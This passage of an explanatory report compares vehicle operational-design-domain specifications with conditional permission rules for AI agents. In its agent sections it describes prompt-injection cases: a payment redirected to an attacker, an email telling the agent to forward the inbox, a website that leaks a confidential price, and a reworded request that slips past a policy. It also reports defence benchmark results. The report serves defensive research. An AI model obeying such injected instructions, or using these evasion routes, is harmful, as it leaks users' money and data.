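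It isn't entirely clear how much this requires. On a strict reading, a developer has to state every dependence that exists. On a weaker one, a developer who chooses to state a dependence has to use the standard format. The same clause gives the weaker reading some support, because it leaves the boundary of the ODD to the manufacturer's discretion. But the clause also requires a definition that lets the system recognise whether it is still inside its ODD. If a vehicle cannot drive safely on rainy nights, the system cannot recognise this from a definition that permits rain and night separately. The strict reading therefore fits the purpose of the clause better, although neither reading includes a method for finding dependences.

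Clause 12 provides for inclusions, exclusions, conditional statements, relationships between attributes, and ways to combine several statements. ASAM describes the ISO format as structured natural language for human users, and OpenODD as mainly intended for processing by computers. BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 to support the ISO standard. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the new edition as a guide that explains the grammar in more detail and adds examples. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, these include detailed examples of how wind and rainfall vary over space and time.

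A boundary in ISO 34503 can also include time. A manufacturer might permit up to two minutes of heavy rainfall. The duration of the rain is then another attribute, so a vehicle can leave its ODD even though the weather, the road and its speed have not changed.

If a developer names a zone as part of the ODD, the standard also includes everything inside the zone by default, unless the developer explicitly excludes it. The choice of a zone can imply other attributes, including environmental ones. For example, if a developer permits a port and mentions rain only in connection with public roads, a literal reading of the ODD includes rain of any intensity in the port. The default saves a lot of writing when a vehicle can handle a whole site, but it also permits any condition there that the developer forgets to exclude.

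Some operating limits depend on the state of the vehicle itself. Thorn and colleagues suggest that after a partial failure a vehicle might continue in a reduced ODD or at a lower speed. A car that has lost its lidar, for example, might still drive by day but not at night. An ODD that describes only the outside world cannot express this rule, because the permitted light conditions depend on which sensors work. ISO 34503 has an informative annex on "operational design conditions", which add internal aspects of the vehicle to the ODD.

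### The wet motorway in two notations

ASAM's working group required OpenODD to support conditional statements. The OpenODD concept paper tried out two notations, Syntax 1 and Syntax 2, and gave many of its examples in both. One example is an ODD in which motorways are suitable only when there is no rain.

Syntax 1 follows OpenSCENARIO 2, ASAM's programming language for test scenarios. An ODD is a collection of constraints, each of which begins with "keep". The paper writes the motorway rule as

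`keep(road_type == motorway => odd_5.weather.rain == none)`

The arrow means "if … then", so the constraint requires dry weather on motorways and doesn't affect other roads. The reversed form described earlier, in which rain rules out motorways, excludes the same situations, so a developer can use whichever is easier to understand.

Syntax 2 looks more like ordinary English:

`SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`

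The paper compares this notation to a database query that selects from all possible situations. A regulator could read the statement without training in programming, but the statement's effect on other roads depends on the rest of the definition. In permissive mode, which allows whatever the ODD does not mention, the vehicle may also use city roads in the rain. In restrictive mode, it may use city roads only if another statement allows them.

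The notations also differ in how a new line affects the ODD. All the constraints in Syntax 1 apply at once, so a new one can shrink the ODD or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it. Syntax 2 has statements that include situations and others that exclude them, so a new line can enlarge or shrink the ODD. The concept paper makes the user responsible for ensuring that several such statements do not change the scope unintentionally. Syntax 1 is harder to read, but its simpler behaviour is an important advantage for safety.

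A conditional rule cannot be recognised by its keyword alone. The paper also uses "except when" to permit rain unless it is medium or heavy. An independent list could express that statement, since it only removes two values from a single attribute. A list cannot express the motorway statement, because it excludes a value of one attribute based on the value of another.

Whether an expression is part of an attribute list or a conditional rule can depend on the taxonomy. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) grew out of a British catalogue of test scenarios. The catalogue described ODDs as simple search queries, which the project concluded would not support all likely uses. ASAM quotes the paper's argument that a taxonomy tree is useful only if people can write expressions like "Rural roads except motorways", because otherwise most ODDs would have to specify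 every item at the ends of the branches. This expression removes a value from a list if rural roads and motorways are values of one road-type attribute, but it is a conditional rule if "rural" describes the zone and "motorway" describes the road.

The wording of a condition also affects how an ODD treats new values in the taxonomy. In one of ASAM's examples, a tree lists low, medium and heavy rainfall and thunderstorms, and cloudbursts are added later. A restrictive ODD still excludes the new value, while a permissive one automatically includes it. If a permissive ODD has a rule excluding motorways in heavy rain, the vehicle may still drive on a motorway in a cloudburst, because the taxonomy lists cloudbursts separately. A rule excluding motorways whenever rainfall is anything other than "none" would cover cloudbursts without any change.

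Some of the paper's paired examples do not match, which shows how easily translating an ODD by hand can change it. One sample ODD requires left-hand traffic in Syntax 1 but declares it unsuitable in Syntax 2. Another allows speeds up to and including 60 km/h in heavy rain in Syntax 1, but only speeds below 60 km/h in Syntax 2.

### Joining a highway domain to an urban one

Many combinations of conditions arise when a developer joins two simple ODDs, such as the concept paper's highway ODD (sunny, up to 130 km/h) and urban ODD (sunny or rainy, up to 50 km/h). The table shows which of these ODDs include each situation.

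| | Up to 50 km/h | Over 50 and up to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| **Highway, sunny** | highway ODD | highway ODD |
| **Highway, rainy** | neither | neither |
| **Urban road, sunny** | urban ODD | neither |
| **Urban road, rainy** | urban ODD | neither |

The combined operational design domain (ODD) should accept only the four combinations of conditions that one of the original ODDs covers. Merging the originals attribute by attribute into a single list produces an ODD that accepts all eight combinations, including four that neither original covers, such as a wet highway at 130 km/h.

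ASAM's combined tree avoids this by attaching a road type to the entries that differ. In the notation of the earlier examples, the combined ODD needs two conditional rules:

(highway → sunny) ∧ (urban road → speed ≤ 50 km/h)

Both original ODDs allow low or medium traffic density and require left-hand traffic, so these entries stay unchanged. Only the attributes on which the two ODDs differ need conditions.

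Two lists can be merged exactly, without any conditions, only if one already contains the other or they differ in a single attribute. For example, if one highway ODD permits sun and another permits rain but they are otherwise identical, they can become one list that permits both. In every other case, the first list permits a value of one attribute that the second lacks, and the second permits a value of a different attribute that the first lacks. The merged list accepts these two values together, although neither original does.

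Syntax 2 can join the two ODDs correctly with one statement, which accepts a situation if it is in either ODD. This works because the statement checks the situation against each ODD as a whole. The developer doesn't have to work out the conditional rules, because the statement refers to the original ODDs by name and so includes their rules.

However, "joining" can mean two opposite things. Elsewhere the paper combines three weather ODDs: one excludes storm-force wind, one allows no more than light rain, and one excludes snow. The result is meant to satisfy all three, and Syntax 2 links them with AND. But in Syntax 1 the paper suggests a function called "union" as an alternative. Suppose there are three levels of wind, four levels of rain, and either snow or no snow, which gives 24 kinds of weather. Only 4 of them satisfy all three ODDs. If "union" has its usual meaning in set theory, the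 combined ODD accepts 22, including a storm with heavy rain but no snow. The term probably refers to a union of the restrictions, which has the same effect as AND. A developer has to know whether each piece describes something the vehicle can do or a restriction it must always respect.

Reusing part of an ODD can lose a conditional rule. In another of the paper's examples, a developer takes the weather conditions from one ODD and everything else from a second. Suppose the first ODD permits rain but excludes motorways when it rains. This rule concerns both weather and roads, so it does not belong only to the weather branch. If the developer copies only the permitted weather, the new ODD includes rain without the motorway restriction that made it safe. To prevent this, the language would have to copy every rule that mentions a copied attribute, or at least warn the developer when a rule is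 omitted.

### The released standard

The finished standard, ASAM's OpenODD 1.0.0, defines a data model in UML, a common notation for software structure, and explains how to store an ODD in several formats. These include YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), spreadsheets, and OpenSCENARIO, the language on which Syntax 1 was based. Users can translate an ODD from one format into another. Conditions are written as modular rules that include or exclude particular circumstances, using terms from a taxonomy.

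Modular rules suit the highway and urban example, since each ODD can be a module. Joining them is easy if the modules contain only inclusions, because a situation then needs to match only one of them. Exclusions need a clear scope. Suppose the highway module excludes rain. If the exclusion applies only inside that module, the combined ODD accepts the correct four cells. If it applies to the whole ODD, rain on urban roads is excluded too, and the ODD accepts only three cells. That error is cautious, but it is dangerous to limit an exclusion to one module when it should apply everywhere. For example, if a ban on flooded roads applied only inside the highway module, the combined ODD could still accept flooded urban roads.

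Any format that OpenODD supports therefore has to preserve the scope of each rule when users translate an ODD. A spreadsheet can do this if it has rows for groups of situations, like the two-row table for motorways and rainfall, or a column for when each rule applies, but a checklist with one answer per attribute cannot.

OpenODD also models three domains that people compare with an ODD: the operational domain, the COD and the target operational domain (the conditions in which somebody plans to deploy the vehicle). This addresses a gap in SAE International's definition, which Shakeri criticises for not relating the ODD to the wider operational domain. Shakeri cites the difficulties that Schwalb and colleagues had in formalising related concepts for an earlier ODD specification. An exclusion rule removes situations from a wider set, and a shared model of that set allows two programs to determine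 the same set of situations that remain.

### Who chooses the rules

The standards cover in detail how to write a condition but leave developers to decide which conditions to write. Thorn and colleagues make the developer responsible for specifying the ODD, and ISO 34503 leaves the boundary to the manufacturer. A company could follow the format and still publish a plain list, with no rule for combinations, for a vehicle that fails on rainy nights. The division is even sharper in map services, where the NDS Association's map format carries only the decision, which may come from written rules, AI analysis or human review.

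AVSC gives the fullest defence of this arrangement. It argues that an ODD depends on the technology, the intended service and the business model, so outsiders cannot specify it beyond the particular limits that regulators impose. A third party also cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing, so AVSC wants manufacturers to describe it in detail. AVSC's member companies benefit from this freedom, but the argument about testing is sound, because no outsider can try every combination of conditions. Testing can still show that a published ODD is wrong if it finds a single combination inside the ODD that the vehicle cannot handle.

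The testing requirements can also leave combinations of conditions untested. ISO 34503 requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes in the ODD, and recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. A developer who tests rain by day and darkness in dry weather has covered both attributes without testing a rainy night. A rule in the ODD against rainy nights would create a boundary that the developer has to test, but the list of attributes alone doesn't identify that combination.

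Cities and regulators can write down the conditions they expect vehicles to handle and compare these with a manufacturer's ODD. In ASAM's example, a city expects fog, snow, cyclists and high traffic density, none of which the vehicle can handle, so the city does not allow it to drive itself there. The comparison checks one attribute at a time. This is reliable when the values listed for one attribute don't depend on another, because the ODD then covers the city's conditions if it permits every value the city expects.

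Comparing attributes one at a time fails when the vehicle's ODD contains a conditional rule. Suppose a manufacturer adds fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic to its ODD but excludes rain at night. The ODD includes both rain and night as separate attributes, so the comparison shows no gap. A city that relied on it would approve a taxi fleet that has to stop whenever it rains after dark.

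## How do permission rules for AI agents make one condition depend on another?

Permission rules for AI agents make one condition depend on another by checking a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A rule might let an agent send money only to a recipient the user named, or email confidential files only to colleagues. Some research systems also check where each argument came from and write new rules for every task. In tests, these systems stop most attacks, but agents using them usually complete fewer ordinary tasks, sometimes far fewer.

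### From a list of tools to conditions on a call

The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that the agent reads. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount. A user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. If the permission is a plain list of tools, the list has to include `send_money`, and the model may then supply any recipient. If an attacker gets the agent to replace BillPay with Mallory, the payment is still allowed because the tool hasn't changed.

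Choosing the tools separately for each task doesn't solve this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. The defence sometimes removed a tool the agent needed and sometimes left a tool open to the attacker, which are the same two kinds of error that lists make. The usual principle in computer security is least privilege, which means granting only the rights a task requires. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and argues that agents need it too. For `send_money`, least privilege has to cover the tool's arguments.

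The obvious repair is to add a list of permitted recipients and a maximum amount. Suppose the user pays BillPay up to $100 and a landlord up to $1,000. A list with both recipients and amounts up to $1,000 would also accept $1,000 for BillPay, so the limit has to depend on the recipient:

(BillPay → amount ≤ $100) ∧ (landlord → amount ≤ $1,000)

This limit changes with conditions, like a vehicle's lower top speed in fog. What the agent may do also depends on the user's task. If the user has asked the agent only to pay the bill, it should send nothing to the landlord, and if the user wants a summary of the bill, it should make no payment.

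If a customer authorises an agent to buy from one merchant, up to a certain sum and before a certain date, the payment mandate is a plain list of three limits that apply separately. It becomes conditional when it covers two merchants with different spending limits, because the limit then depends on the merchant. Two separate mandates would work equally well, as long as the software checks each payment against one whole mandate and doesn't combine the merchant from one with the limit from the other.

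Rules about arguments are always conditional on the tool, because different tools have different arguments. For example, only a tool that sends or pays something has a recipient. In practice, each tool gets its own list of permitted arguments. This is enough for many purposes, but it fails when two arguments of the same tool depend on each other, as the recipient and the amount do here.

### Email, confidential data and outsiders

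Suppose an agent has two tools, one that sends email and one that writes entries in the company's own ledger. Either tool can handle public or confidential data, and the recipient of the email, or of the payment recorded in the ledger, can be a colleague or an outsider. The only thing the company wants to prevent is the agent emailing confidential data to an outsider. A ledger entry about an outsider may contain confidential terms because it stays inside the company.

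| | Public, colleague | Public, outsider | Confidential, colleague | Confidential, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | wanted | wanted | wanted | not wanted |
| **Ledger** | wanted | wanted | wanted | wanted |

The company wants to allow seven of the eight cases. To keep out the eighth, a list has to exclude email, confidential data or outsiders entirely, and excluding any one of them leaves only four cases. Any list that covers all seven also allows the eighth.

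Rules about two attributes do better, but they still exclude too much. Banning all email to outsiders would stop the agent from sending them a public price list. Banning confidential data whenever an outsider is involved would block the ledger entry, and banning confidential data from email would block messages to colleagues. Each of these rules accepts six cases. Only a rule about all three attributes accepts exactly seven:

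¬(email ∧ confidential ∧ outsider)

As with rain, darkness and roadworks, any two of the values are allowed together but all three are not, so a manager who checks the attributes in pairs will miss the forbidden combination.

The rule is easy to write, but a policy engine may not be able to apply it. The tool call includes the tool and the recipient but usually not the data class, because an email contains text and no reliable label. If the agent supplies the label, an attacker who has misled the agent may also get it to label a confidential file as public, and the rule will let the email through. The alternatives are to scan the text for sensitive content or to track where it came from.

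### Checking where a value came from

ToolFence keeps track of where the values in a call came from. Before the agent starts work, a separate model reads the user's request and the trusted definitions of the tools. It sees no emails, web pages or other outside text. From these it writes a set of contracts, each of which names a tool, the kind of effect it has, the number of times the agent may use it, and a binding for each argument. There are three types of binding:

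- An attested argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular tool that the agent has already run in this session.
- A free argument may take any value the model chooses.

In the BillPay example, the contract attests the recipient and the amount and permits one use. When the agent proposes a payment, software with no language model looks for a contract that covers the tool and all the arguments, then compares each value with its binding, then checks that the contract has a use left and that the task has reached the right stage. A payment to Mallory fails because the recipient doesn't match, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the agent has already used the contract once.

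Derived bindings handle tasks in which the user doesn't know a value in advance. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever is named in a particular bill, the recipient must appear in the output of the tool that read that bill. An account number from another message doesn't qualify, and the payment fails if the agent hasn't read the bill yet. The permitted recipient depends on the bill's contents, so it can't be put in a fixed list beforehand.

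If the first set of contracts omits a tool that the task turns out to need, ToolFence records the blocked call as a proposal. An isolated reviewer, which can be another language model, then approves or rejects it. After approval, the agent must propose the call again, and the software checks it against the new contract.

Bindings on the recipient would not be enough to prevent the confidential email. If the user wants to write to an outside supplier and the contract does not restrict the email's text, the supplier's address passes the check and the model can still put confidential data in the message. To prevent this, the contract would also have to bind the text or the attachment to a permitted source.

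Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use categories instead of exact values. ActGov assigns each sensitive argument a role, such as payee, calendar participant or destination for a file. It also assigns the argument one of six origins:

- the user named it explicitly
- it comes from a trusted document that belongs to the task
- the agent derived it from the context of the task
- it comes from untrusted, injected content
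- the model made it up
- its origin is unknown

One of ActGov's rules makes the permitted origins of a value depend on its role, meaning what the agent would use it for. A payee might have to come from the user, for example, while a calendar participant could come from the context of the task.

ActGov's rules form three layers. The first limits each task to the tools and resources it needs. The second contains prohibitions that hold in every task. One blocks any action that sends data or money out unless the user's task calls for it. This is an "only together" rule linking the action to the task. The third layer deals with unclear cases, such as a value the model made up, and can require a person's approval.

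A fixed program applies these rules, but a language model assigns many of the roles and origins. Assigning them is a smaller job than judging whether an action is safe, and probably harder to subvert. But if the model classifies an attacker's account number as one that the user named, the program will apply the rules as if the user had named it.

### Allow, ask or deny

An agent's permission rules can have a third outcome besides yes and no, which is to ask a person. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, define a decision function for their agent software:

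D(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {allow, prompt, deny}

Each rule in the policy has an outcome and three tests, which check the tool's name, the arguments and the current state. The rule applies only if all three tests succeed, so a single rule can forbid a combination of conditions. To stop the confidential email, a rule would test for the email tool, an outside address and a state in which the agent is handling confidential data.

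Agentao checks its rules in a fixed order. It first denies calls that are always unsafe, then, in read-only mode, any that would change data, and then any the operator has prohibited for this run. It next applies the host application's rules, where the first match decides, and then the general rules for the current mode. If no rule matches, Agentao prompts a person when the tool is marked as needing confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

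Because of this order, a broad rule that allows email, placed early among the host's rules, overrides a later one that forbids emailing confidential data to outsiders. The prohibition is safer among the rules for the run, which Agentao checks first. The last step in the order makes the policy permissive, in ASAM's sense, for any tool without a confirmation mark. Progent instead blocks every call that no rule allows.

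Jin and colleagues' main example is a customer-support agent that may draft replies freely but needs permission to send them. In their formula, Agentao allows a reply if its confidence value is at least 0.9 and denies it otherwise. However, the model proposes this value along with the other arguments, so a wrong reply is sent if the model gives it a high enough value. In their explanation, they mention two thresholds, which would leave room for human review between them, but the formula has only one. They have not evaluated Agentao quantitatively, so it shows how to write such rules but not how well they work.

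Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or make the agent ask first. A rule consists of a tool name and usually a pattern, so `Bash(aws *)` covers every shell command that starts with "aws". Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. A user therefore cannot deny all "aws" commands and then allow one harmless exception, but has to narrow the deny rule instead. Deny and ask rules can also match particular input parameters.

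The rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, match the opening words of a command, and the most restrictive matching rule applies. An example in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows commands that begin with "gh", then "pr", then either "view" or "list", so that the agent can inspect proposed code changes without approval. Each pattern lists the permitted words for each position independently. Several patterns together can make one condition depend on another, such as by allowing "list" after one command but not after another. The rules cannot depend on how sensitive the data is or what the user asked for, because neither is part of the command.

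An ODD boundary has no such third outcome, since a situation is either inside or outside. A car that leaves its ODD may ask a human to take over, but the human then has to drive. An agent that asks for approval needs a decision about one action and afterwards carries on by itself. In logical terms, approval is one more attribute, and the rule for the confidential email becomes

(email ∧ confidential ∧ outsider) → approved

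An agent can also wait for an answer or do without the action, but a car on a motorway has to do something in the meantime.

Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so asking is less useful than it appears. If an agent asks about every email to outsiders, the user may stop reading its questions because most of them concern harmless messages. With a precise conditional rule, the agent asks only about the cases that matter. In unattended work there may be nobody to ask, so the operator has to settle those cases in advance, much as a driverless car needs a fallback that does not rely on a driver.

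Permission rules that depend on an agent's action are harder to evade than rules that depend on the wording of a request. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes policies for IBM's CUGA agent that intervene at five points, from the user's request to the final answer. Most are triggered by keywords, similarity to a phrase, the application in use, the agent's state or a tool. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a policy on requests blocks it. An attacker then rewords the request and gets past that policy. The agent writes code to delete the database, but a later policy detects the tool call in the code and pauses for human approval.

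### Cedar rules at a tool gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy engine for agents, which it released in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools and checks each call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source permissions language. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The order of the rules does not matter, so a rule cannot override another just by coming first.

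The main example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* permits bulk discounts when the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. For a given tool, this rule is a plain list of conditions, even though it uses "when" and "unless". The customer, the quantity and the products are each checked separately against a permitted set or range.

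A later version in the same article is conditional. It permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the product is a limited edition and the quantity exceeds 200, so the maximum quantity now depends on the product. AWS uses this change to show how misleading such rules can be. Adding the quantity condition looks stricter, but it permits more, because the previous version excluded limited editions altogether. A discount on 73 limited-edition items, for example, was forbidden before and is now allowed.

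According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these rules can refer only to the caller, the tool and the input parameters of the call. A rule can test the caller's role under either login method, but tags such as customer status are available under only one. Cedar can test numbers, text, lists and whether an optional field is present. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that lets only administrators and managers delete a resource, and another that accepts only certain countries for a shipping quote.

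Cedar can express the rule about confidential email if the email tool has a parameter for the data class, but the model fills in that parameter. In its discount example, AWS distinguishes the customer's status, which comes from a login token the model cannot alter, from the quantity and products, which come from the model's call. A wrong quantity does limited harm there because the discount applies to whatever the call orders. But mislabeling an email's data class defeats the rule, because the email goes out with the same contents. The company would need trusted software to set the label.

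The AWS sources conflict on whether a rule can use the current time. The article on Cedar includes a rule that uses it to refuse refunds more than 90 days after the order. According to the documentation on schema constraints, a rule can use only the call's own inputs. If the documentation is right, a rule cannot enforce the expiry date of a payment mandate, and somebody would have to remove the permission on that date.

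Most attributes of a vehicle's ODD describe the world around the car, such as rain or the type of road, and the car measures them with its own sensors. The most important attributes in an agent's rules describe what the agent proposes to do. The policy engine can read values such as the recipient and the amount directly from the call, and it can stop the action before it has any effect. But the agent being restricted also supplies many of these values, and an attacker may have influenced them to get past a particular rule, which is a more targeted failure than rain blinding a sensor.

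### Security gained and tasks lost

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. AgentDojo puts malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads during office, banking and travel tasks. ASB also puts them in the agent's memory, MCPTox puts them in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads them over many records in a long task. The table gives the results for the model Qwen3-max without a defence and with ToolFence.

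| | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **AgentDojo** | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| **ASB** | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| **MCPTox** | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| **AgentLAB** | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

ToolFence prevented most attacks but reduced the share of tasks agents completed by one to four percentage points. During an attack, however, agents completed more of their tasks with ToolFence than without it, since attacks also distract agents. ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds on a sample of AgentDojo tasks.

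The best evidence that arguments matter comes from tests that removed parts of the system. With Llama3.3-70B on ASB, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system. Without the checks on argument values, 24.0% succeeded, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. Removing the review of missing tools left security about the same but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence at all. Even precise fixed rules were too strict for tasks whose steps the first model could not foresee.

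Another experiment added conditions one at a time. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a permission that named only the tool accepted 89% of unauthorised calls. Adding the source of the values reduced this to 85%, then adding the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 6%. The researchers had added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the test, which probably account for most of the improvement from the last two conditions, so the results don't show that the source matters least.

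The calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number came from where the rule required, and checking a value's origin cannot detect that the user was deceived. ToolFence performed worst on AgentLAB, where attackers made a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task and the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. Combinations that build up over several calls need a different kind of rule.

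ActGov blocked nearly all attacks but caused a larger drop in completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks require the agent to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. The table again compares the agent with and without the defence.

| | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
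| **DeepSeek-v4-pro** | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| **Qwen3.6-flash** | 6.9% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 3.1% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 3.6% → 0.0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. With MiniMax-M2.5 on AgentDojo, ActGov prevents about three successful attacks per hundred attempts, but the agent completes about twelve fewer tasks per hundred when there is no attack. One stolen transfer could easily outweigh a dozen unfinished tasks for an agent that makes payments, but one successful attack on an agent that summarises public web pages probably would not.

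With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, CUGA's policies raised the success rate from 75% to 100% on 27 customer-care tasks and from 49.2% to 82.3% on 26 business tasks. Success rose because many of the policies are instructions rather than restrictions. They list the steps of a procedure, warn about unreliable tools or have the agent decline questions it cannot answer. Shlomov and colleagues did not measure how many harmful actions the policies prevented, so their results provide little evidence about the drawbacks of forbidding combinations.

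### When a model writes the rules

A manufacturer defines an ODD once and revises it occasionally, while an agent's rules can be new for every task. In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow particular tools with particular arguments. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent finds that the list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules for those steps. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model limits messages to that recipient.

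One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This might lead the model that writes the rules to propose allowing the forwarding. Progent therefore passes every change to a solver, a program that decides whether anything can satisfy a set of logical constraints. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the change takes effect automatically. If one exists, the change counts as an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo were expansions.

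The model can write bad rules in the first place. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on these grounds, noting that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that malicious text might lead it to relax them. The solver partly addresses the second problem because it detects any expansion of the policy. But it only compares the new policy with the old one, so it cannot determine whether the first policy was right or whether an expansion serves the user or the attacker.

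In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the rules stopped most attacks. With GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the rules, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it approve every expansion automatically. The first policy alone reduced them to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. On ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

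The evidence suggests that models write overly strict rules more often than overly loose ones. When Zhang and colleagues retested Progent with DeepSeek-v4-pro, it completed 81.6% of the ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, more than ActGov, but only 21.7% on AgentDyn. Few attacks succeeded on either benchmark. ActGov had an advantage on AgentDyn because GPT-5.5 wrote its rules and refined them over ten rounds with human review, using half of the benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks. The same ordinary task could appear in both halves, while Progent had to write its rules from each request.

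ActGov's own results show the same tendency when it lacks these advantages. Three models each wrote rules for AgentDyn in only five rounds, with no human review. Attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under each set of rules, but the agent completed between 28% and 53% of ordinary tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules. Rules developed on AgentDojo and applied to AgentDyn blocked every attack but let the agent complete only 10% of its tasks. Some of ActGov's rules are very specific, such as one about reading a bank balance before paying a bill, so it isn't surprising that they transfer badly.

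These results may make model-written rules look safer than they are. A rule that is too strict shows up as soon as it blocks an ordinary task, but a rule that is too loose goes unnoticed unless one of the benchmark's limited set of attacks exploits it.

People also make mistakes when writing rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to limit refunds to $500 or less, but its sample rule permits only amounts below $500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. Automated analysis can find rules that contradict each other or permit everything, but it would not find this error without a separate statement of the intended limit, because the rule is internally consistent.

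It is sensible for people to write the prohibitions that should always hold and for a model to write the permissions for each task. Progent supports this with generic policies, which it checks before the task's own rules. If a generic policy forbids a call, the task's rules cannot allow it, even if an attacker has influenced what the model wrote. Shi and colleagues also state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one, but their algorithm does not guarantee this, because the task's rules decide any call that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids. A company that wants to keep confidential data out of emails to outsiders therefore has to forbid that combination explicitly in the generic policy. If the company only left it off the list of permitted actions, the model could still permit it.

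## What happens when a forbidden combination builds up over several steps?

An AI agent can complete a forbidden combination one permitted step at a time, so a check that looks only at the current tool call can miss it. To catch it, the policy engine has to record what the agent has already done. Banks and auditors have used rules based on past actions for decades, and versions for agents stop nearly all the attacks in current tests. The main drawback is that the growing record eventually blocks ordinary work. Clearing the record or dividing the work among several agents can let the combination through again.

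### A run in which every call passes

On a rainy night, a car can check for rain and darkness at the same moment, but an agent can read a private file in one step and write to an outsider ten steps later. Suppose a company's agent is preparing for a negotiation with a supplier, and its permissions cover internal files, web pages and email to suppliers. The table shows four steps from the run.

| Step | Tool call | Checked alone | Private data read so far | Untrusted text read so far |
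|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Look up the meeting in the internal calendar | allowed | no | no |
| **2** | Open a memo with the highest price the company would pay | allowed | yes | no |
| **5** | Open the supplier's website | allowed | yes | yes |
| **12** | Email the supplier | allowed | yes | yes |

If the website contains hidden instructions, the email may reveal the price. The earlier rule against emailing confidential data to outsiders can't catch this unless the email carries a reliable label. The last two columns offer a substitute. They need only two yes-or-no entries, and the rule becomes

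(private data read ∧ untrusted text read) → ¬(message to an outsider)

This is an ordinary conditional rule in which the record supplies two extra attributes of the situation. ISO's example of permitting two minutes of heavy rain is similar, because the vehicle has to time the rain. The rain eventually stops, but the agent's entries stay at "yes" for the rest of the session because it can't undo having read a file.

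The order of the steps also matters, because a message sent before step 2 cannot reveal the memo. An agent that reads private data, reads untrusted text and sends a message, once each, can do so in six possible orders. The rule above blocks only the two in which the message comes last. A blunter rule, which bans any session that includes all three steps, blocks all six. But the company can enforce the blunter rule before the run begins, by leaving out one of the tools.

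### The Chinese Wall

A market analyst at a financial firm may not advise one company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this rule into a mathematical model. They group files by company, and group competing companies, such as oil companies, into a conflict-of-interest class. The computer keeps a table of which files each user has opened. It grants a request if the user has already opened files from the same company, or has opened nothing yet in that company's class, and then updates the table.

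An analyst who opens Oil Company A's files can still open Bank A's, but can no longer open Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, the wall would have blocked Oil Company A's instead. Nobody can list the permitted files in advance, because they depend on which files the analyst freely chooses to open.

Brewer and Nash illustrate this with three classes of three companies each. A user could hold files from any of 512 subsets of the nine companies. The wall allows none or one company from each class, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 subsets. A fixed list of companies for each user can name at most one per class, which allows only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

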